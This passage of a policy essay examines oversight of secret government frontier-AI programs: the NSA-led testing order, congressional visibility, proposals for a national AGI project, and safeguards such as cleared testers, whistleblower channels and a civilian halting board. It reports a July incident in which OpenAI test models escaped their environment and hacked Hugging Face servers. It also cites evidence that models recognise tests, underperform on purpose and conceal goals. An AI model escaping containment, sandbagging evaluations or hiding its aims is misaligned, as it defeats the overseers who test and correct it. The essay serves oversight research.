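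If Protect Democracy won, it would get documents, not a ruling on whether the program is lawful. To get that ruling, someone would have to show that the program had injured them. The companies have the best chance of doing so, but they have agreed to take part and have much to lose by suing. A business that the government rejected as a trusted partner may not know it was considered. Planet's restrictions on satellite images posed a similar problem, because they followed a voluntary request and there was no order to challenge.

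### The government's reasons for secrecy

There are strong reasons to keep the test itself secret. Hickok dislikes the program but accepts that a published test would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A company could also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

The list of trusted partners is harder to judge. The government argues that it derives from customer lists that the companies supplied in confidence. Publishing it would also tell thieves which organizations hold a powerful hacking tool not yet available to others. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any, which would let outsiders see whether the rules favor political friends or large companies.

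The Daily Signal reports that officials have cited national security and the fact that the document is still evolving as reasons for not publishing the framework. The second reason is weak, since agencies publish rules and revise them all the time. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, sensibly argued that there might be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Most of the privacy board's members had made a similar distinction about surveillance law.

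The government's case is strongest for cryptography. A bank cannot replace its ciphers overnight, and an attacker who learned how to break them today could do so until the switch was complete. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the research from the companies, which police their own security. These are good reasons to delay publication and guard the findings closely, but weaker reasons to stop looking for weaknesses, because the companies cannot warn anyone about one they have not found.

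### What Congress had seen

Hickok points out that the order does not require officials to report to Congress, even in summary, and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. By contrast, managers of the Pentagon's special access programs must notify the defense committees before starting a new one. Protect Democracy alleged in its September lawsuit that Congress had not seen the framework. Officials may have briefed a few members in private, but there is no public record of it.

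Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was disappointing that the White House had blocked the framework's release, and Tucker reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, urged the White House to publish the framework and argued that Congress should be involved (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

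In July the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, had set out questions they might ask about the order. The order does not define the models it covers. It relies on existing funding, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It is unclear which organizations should do the technical work and with what resources. The service also suggested that Congress consider whether voluntary review is enough or whether the law should require testing before release.

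Its analysts saw gaps in a voluntary system. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. They also warned that government systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would become a target for spies.

The question about money matters in practice because appropriations committees have no separate budget line to cut or attach conditions to when agencies run a program from general funds. Critics of the B-2 bomber, by contrast, eventually had a budget to argue about.

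Congress had one source of leverage. GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and members could have demanded the framework in return for their votes to extend those protections, which were due to lapse on September 30. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The Senate passed an extension to December 11, while the House's bill did not include one. The government has since cited the same law as a reason to withhold the framework from the public.

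### What researchers could still do

In 2026, anyone could pay to use a released frontier model and publish its faults, and companies invited some outside groups to see much more, so researchers did not have to rely on the NSA to study frontier AI.

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed. The company acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

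OpenAI had also invited two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy, they used about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and found that some 700 had joined the attack. The public had two detailed accounts within about six weeks, one of them from people who did not work for OpenAI, whereas the Air Force's report on the 1948 B-29 crash took about half a century to reach the families.

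The government's review could also come too late to prevent an incident like this one. The models broke out while OpenAI was still testing them, but officials had encouraged companies to submit models close to release. Protect Democracy argues that outside evaluators cannot know whether the government tests for this kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave the same gap in testing.

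Outside access to the companies also had limits. OpenAI chose whom to invite, and an evaluator that relies on invitations has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Outside access also did not extend to the cryptography findings, which the companies had discussed closely with the government but described publicly in a few paragraphs.

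## A government-exclusive frontier model: who could check it

If the US government built the best AI model, or took over the companies that could, and kept it for its own use, outsiders could no longer buy access to it. The proposed goal of such a project is usually superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

### The case for a single government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early case that the US government would run a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all mental tasks. He predicted that the project would be running by 2027 or 2028, with superintelligence soon after. He thought this could happen without outright nationalization, because the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily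 and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

One reason he gave was that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies without help from US intelligence agencies. He also expected superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and argued that a democratic government should command it. In his view, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders had restrained the government for centuries, whereas the AI companies' governance arrangements had failed their first test.

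Aschenbrenner had much less to say about oversight. He expected Congress to be involved, partly because the project would cost trillions of dollars. In a footnote he wrote that neither Congress nor the vice president had known about the Manhattan Project. (A few congressional leaders did learn of it in 1944.) He suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials, but wrote that "scarcely any attention" had gone into working out how the checks and balances would work.

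In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how to run one. They drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Many of their sources are anonymous, so readers cannot easily check this conclusion.

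They took oversight more seriously than Aschenbrenner had. If the project succeeded, they warned, a few people would control the technology, and a political appointee on a four-year term might have more power than any leader in history. They wanted the overseers to talk constantly with the project's researchers, because officials dealing with AI companies often hear only what the companies' policy teams choose to pass on. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. They also wanted the overseers to be able to halt the work after a serious security breach, or if controlling a superintelligence looked too difficult.

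Harris and Harris acknowledged that checks slow a project down and that every additional overseer might leak. Their own study illustrates the difficulty. They write that one asset would be especially valuable in a close race with China where nobody is confident of controlling the AI, but the public version blacks out what that asset is.

Support for a takeover comes from the left as well as from people worried about China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that such a dangerous technology should not stay in the hands of oligarchs.

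### The case against

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race for it. A rival that expected to lose the race would have a motive to attack the project before it finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat armies, the result would be catastrophic. The few people in charge of the system would also have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

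They expect a race to produce a system built quickly, in secret and without public input. They also doubt that secrecy would work, since Soviet spies learned key information about the Manhattan Project even though most of Congress didn't know about the bomb.

They do not think a race is inevitable. In their simplified model, two countries each choose whether to race. Each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. Suppose a country thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *p*:

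value of holding back = 10*p*

value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. The points are only illustrative, but they show why inspection matters. A country that can check on its rival has better reason to believe that the rival is holding back. A treaty with inspections might even let Chinese officials see things that most American researchers could not.

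Harris and Harris point out that the argument about concentrated power also applies to a private company, so the question is which owner outsiders could restrain. Aschenbrenner relied on the government's existing checks, but these work only if the people responsible for them are informed. The surveillance court and Congress had the authority to stop the NSA's phone-records program, but it still ran in secret for seven years under a law that did not authorize it. The court had heard only the government's side, and most members of Congress knew very little about the program. To check a frontier model, the court and Congress would have to do better with a technology that is much harder to understand than phone records.

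Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that the country needs a large AI program but want to model it on Apollo, the civilian Moon program. Craig Martell was formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. But Apollo was public, and they think a secret military program would make people distrust AI, much as the association with nuclear weapons hurt nuclear power.

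Apollo's openness helped outsiders learn about errors. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA's review board reported within about three months and Congress questioned officials in public. But publishing a full account of a model's hacking methods might help someone attack a bank, a risk the fire report did not carry. Chessen and Martell want strong protection against theft of the models, so parts of their program would have to be secret.

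Other critics object to the secrecy or to comparisons with the atomic bomb. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would increase the risks of losing control of AI and concentrating power. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### One black box inside another

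In *The Double Black Box* (2025), University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks gives a reason to expect the usual checks to work worse on AI than on earlier secret programs. She describes one black box inside another. The outer box is national security secrecy, which hides programs from the public and most officials. The inner box is the AI system. A neural network's answer comes from the combined effect of a huge number of values learned in training, so even its designers often cannot explain why it gave that answer.

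Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice reviewed the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025) and described how the two boxes together weaken each check. Government lawyers must decide whether an operation is legal, but may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train the system behind it. Legislators may not know that AI helped write an intelligence report, or how autonomously a weapon acted, so they cannot tell which failures to investigate. They may also not want to investigate, because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

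Deeks added in a 2025 podcast by Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, also called *The Double Black Box*, that Congress can call a cabinet secretary back and keep asking until the answers make sense. An AI system can also give a plausible explanation of its decision, she said, but it may have made it up. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, replied that people do this too, sometimes without knowing it.

In her book, she assumed that AGI was not imminent. When asked what would change if it were, she said the problem would be similar but worse. Congress would struggle to understand the technology, and the agencies that controlled it would gain power over those that did not.

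Her second box is not entirely new. In 2009 the NSA's director told the surveillance court that no single person fully understood the phone-records system, although it was ordinary software. For anyone who gets past the secrecy, a model is in some ways easier to examine than an official. A tester with a copy can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one detail and ask again, then read a log of everything it did. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, used such logs to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Access to the model is therefore the most important thing an outsider could get.

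### What outsiders could learn without the model

Outsiders would probably know that a government project existed. The specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris agreed that the energy use of a data center large enough for superintelligence would be impossible to hide from adversaries. Journalists could look for the site in satellite pictures and for its power supply in public records. That would give them an idea of the project's scale, but not of what the model could do.

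The best evidence about a secret model's dangerous skills would come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the values a model learned in training. If an open-weight model can break into a company's network, a stronger secret model very probably can too. So once public models catch up, outsiders can study a danger that the government has not disclosed.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been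 six to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI put the gap for hacking at six to seven months in October, using the newer GLM-5.3. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists estimates of overall ability, which put open models about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. These are different measures, so they do not show whether the gap is growing.

The true gap may be larger than those numbers. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions.

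All these estimates also compare open models with closed models that companies have tested or released, and a government's model might be well ahead of those. If it were a year ahead of commercial models, and open models trailed commercial ones by six or seven months, outsiders would first see the same hacking skill in an open model about a year and a half after the government had it.

Even that assumes open developers keep up their pace. One way they may do so is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, but outsiders couldn't query a secret model. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. And if the project absorbed the American companies, outsiders might have to rely mainly on Chinese models to judge an American one.

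Still, delayed evidence can be useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. Secret information wasn't needed to show that software makers had to deliver fixes faster.

A model's hidden tendencies, such as lying about its work, cheating on tests or pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, depend on the details of its training. Two models with equal hacking skill may differ completely in honesty, so testing one tells outsiders little about the other. Outsiders can show that a training method sometimes produces deception, which is a good reason to look for it in the government's model, but somebody has to test that model to find out whether it deceives people.

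Even a tester who can question the model might miss a dangerous skill or hidden goal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them, deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, and conceal their goals. A few days of questioning the model would therefore not be enough. The tester would also need the training records and the logs of the model's ordinary work, where it had less reason to think anyone was checking.

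### Letting testers in

The most direct proposal is to give outside experts security clearances and access to the model. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, though government agencies would still make the final decision.

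The added security risk would be modest, because these centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings. But Liu considers them independent because they take no money from the companies whose models they would test. That argument fails if the government is the developer, since the Pentagon could be paying both the builders and the assessors. University researchers or a group like METR would be more independent, but the government could refuse them clearances.

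The public would see only what the assessors were free to publish, so the terms of the review would matter. The Skipjack panel had about a month and relied mostly on the NSA's own tests, while the Drell panel on nuclear safety gave figures that other experts could dispute. A useful AI panel would need a guaranteed unclassified report and enough time to run its own tests. The June order provides for neither a panel nor a report. Its review covers only models that developers volunteer, so it would not cover a model the government built for itself.

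A civilian agency could test the model and regularly publish the results for outsiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing center at NIST, has the most relevant experience. It could report how a model scored and what went wrong without publishing the test questions, though spies would have one more agency to target. The White House could easily stop the reports, and according to news accounts it asked the center to do so in June. The agency would also need enough experts to disagree with the intelligence agencies. NIST lacked that expertise when it accepted the NSA's random-number generator.

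The June order gave the main decisions to the NSA instead. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory under the Energy Department. But the bill is aimed at companies' models, and the department builds nuclear weapons, so it might itself be running a secret AI project.

### Telling Congress and the courts

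Deeks wants a law, modeled on the rules for covert action, that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and require the executive branch to report them to Congress. She also proposes a joint committee on AI. Covert-action reports go only to the intelligence committees, and sometimes only to a few congressional leaders. A rule that informed every member would go further, and voters would then learn whatever members were free to repeat.

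Patel argues that a covert action is a single event that officials can report, but an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results, so Congress would have to decide which of them mattered. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests useful triggers for reporting, although she intended them for reports to the project's own leaders. Researchers would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model (adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.

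Informing all 535 members of Congress would carry a larger risk of leaks than any other proposal. Officials could reduce that risk by reporting that a model could break into power stations, for example, without explaining how. A president might veto the law, and committee leaders could obstruct it, as happened in 2011, when the House Intelligence Committee did not offer the paper on phone records to other members. Members would also need cleared staff to help them judge the reports.

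A joint committee might end up promoting the project, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did with nuclear weapons. The June order requires no reports to Congress. If the project were a Pentagon special access program, existing law would require 30 days' notice to the defense committees before it started, but not to the rest of Congress.

Courts would see much less. The surveillance court can already appoint cleared advisers to explain technology, and Patel suggests that Congress require the government to tell the court about the training data and error rates of any AI used in a surveillance request. The public could learn some of this from the court's declassified opinions, which Patel cites as evidence that agencies can safely release more than people assume. The security risk is small because only a few advisers would see the secrets. But the judge could decline to appoint an adviser,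 and officials could black out passages about AI before releasing an opinion.

The court also deals only with surveillance, so no judge would automatically review a model that the government used to design weapons or hack foreign networks. The June order does not change this.

### Staff who speak up

A project's own researchers would probably be the first to notice a dangerous tendency in its model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent, based partly on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, an employee's technical objection goes to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the panel's decision. Under her proposal, a representative could argue the case to keep the researcher anonymous.

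Existing legal protection is uncertain because it covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which may be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI company employees and contractors who report certain dangers, but it was not designed for people in a secret government program. The June order contains no such protection.

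Outsiders would learn of a researcher's complaint only if an inspector general or a member of Congress could publish something about it. Managers might also revoke the researcher's security clearance, which would end the job without a formal punishment for speaking up. The security risk should be low, since the complaint would go to people with clearances. A channel that worked might prevent leaks by giving worried employees an alternative to handing documents to a newspaper, as Snowden did.

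### Publishing later, and publishing accidents

Some secrets could be declassified on a fixed date. Executive Order 13526 already requires officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify something, normally no more than ten years ahead, with longer periods for sensitive material. Ten years would be too late for outsiders to correct mistakes in an AI project, because by then the model would be obsolete and the people who approved it would probably have moved on.

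A better trigger might be the release of an open-weight model with similar abilities. Anyone could then study those abilities, and the government would lose little by publishing its old test results. It might still need to withhold the weights and any attack that worked on unrepaired systems. The agency that held the records could delay publication by claiming an exception or working slowly. The government was already late in publishing a surveillance court opinion in November 2026. The June order sets no date for publishing the classified test or its results.

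Accident reports would be more useful because they would arrive sooner. The public learned about OpenAI's July break-in within about six weeks, in enough detail for other companies to check their own safeguards. A government project could report what its model did, what harm followed and which protection failed, after a short delay to repair the fault. An enemy could learn something about the model's abilities and weaknesses from these reports, so the project's managers would always have a reason to refuse to publish them.

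California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is to publish anonymous summaries from 2027. But a state cannot impose that duty on a federal program, and the June order does not require public incident reports from anyone.

### A board that could stop the project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government project is a good idea, but proposes seven safeguards in case one happens. They include reporting rules and the channel for dissent, a team to prepare for crises with other countries, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. The most important is a civilian board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training a model at a new scale or using it internally.

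Hastings-Woodhouse's closest model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. She wants Congress to give the AI board binding power, which the privacy board did not have over the phone-records program. At each stage, the project's technical teams would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and the riskiest steps would need more than a simple majority.

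Without waiting for the board, any member of a technical team who saw an extreme and imminent danger could also halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would avoid using the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A spy might use this power for sabotage, but a false alarm would delay the project by only an hour or so unless senior people extended the pause.

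She concedes that nobody may know how to prove that a very advanced model is safe before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board would face the most pressure over these pauses, because officials who thought China was close behind would want to continue.

Most of these safeguards would operate in secret. A special inspector general, like the one who oversaw reconstruction in Afghanistan, could give the public a partial view. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the unclassified parts of those reports must become public within 60 days. Outsiders might also join a proposed effort to develop ways to check countries' compliance with an AI treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the effort's staff would need less strict clearances than the people building the model, and that it could work with foreign researchers.

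The June order creates neither the board nor the inspector general. Congress would have to pass a law to give the board its powers, and a president who disliked its decisions might try to remove its members, as the Trump administration did with the Democrats on the privacy board. The law would therefore need to specify what happens if the AI board has too few members to vote. If the project could then continue without the board's approval, a president could get around the board by firing its members.
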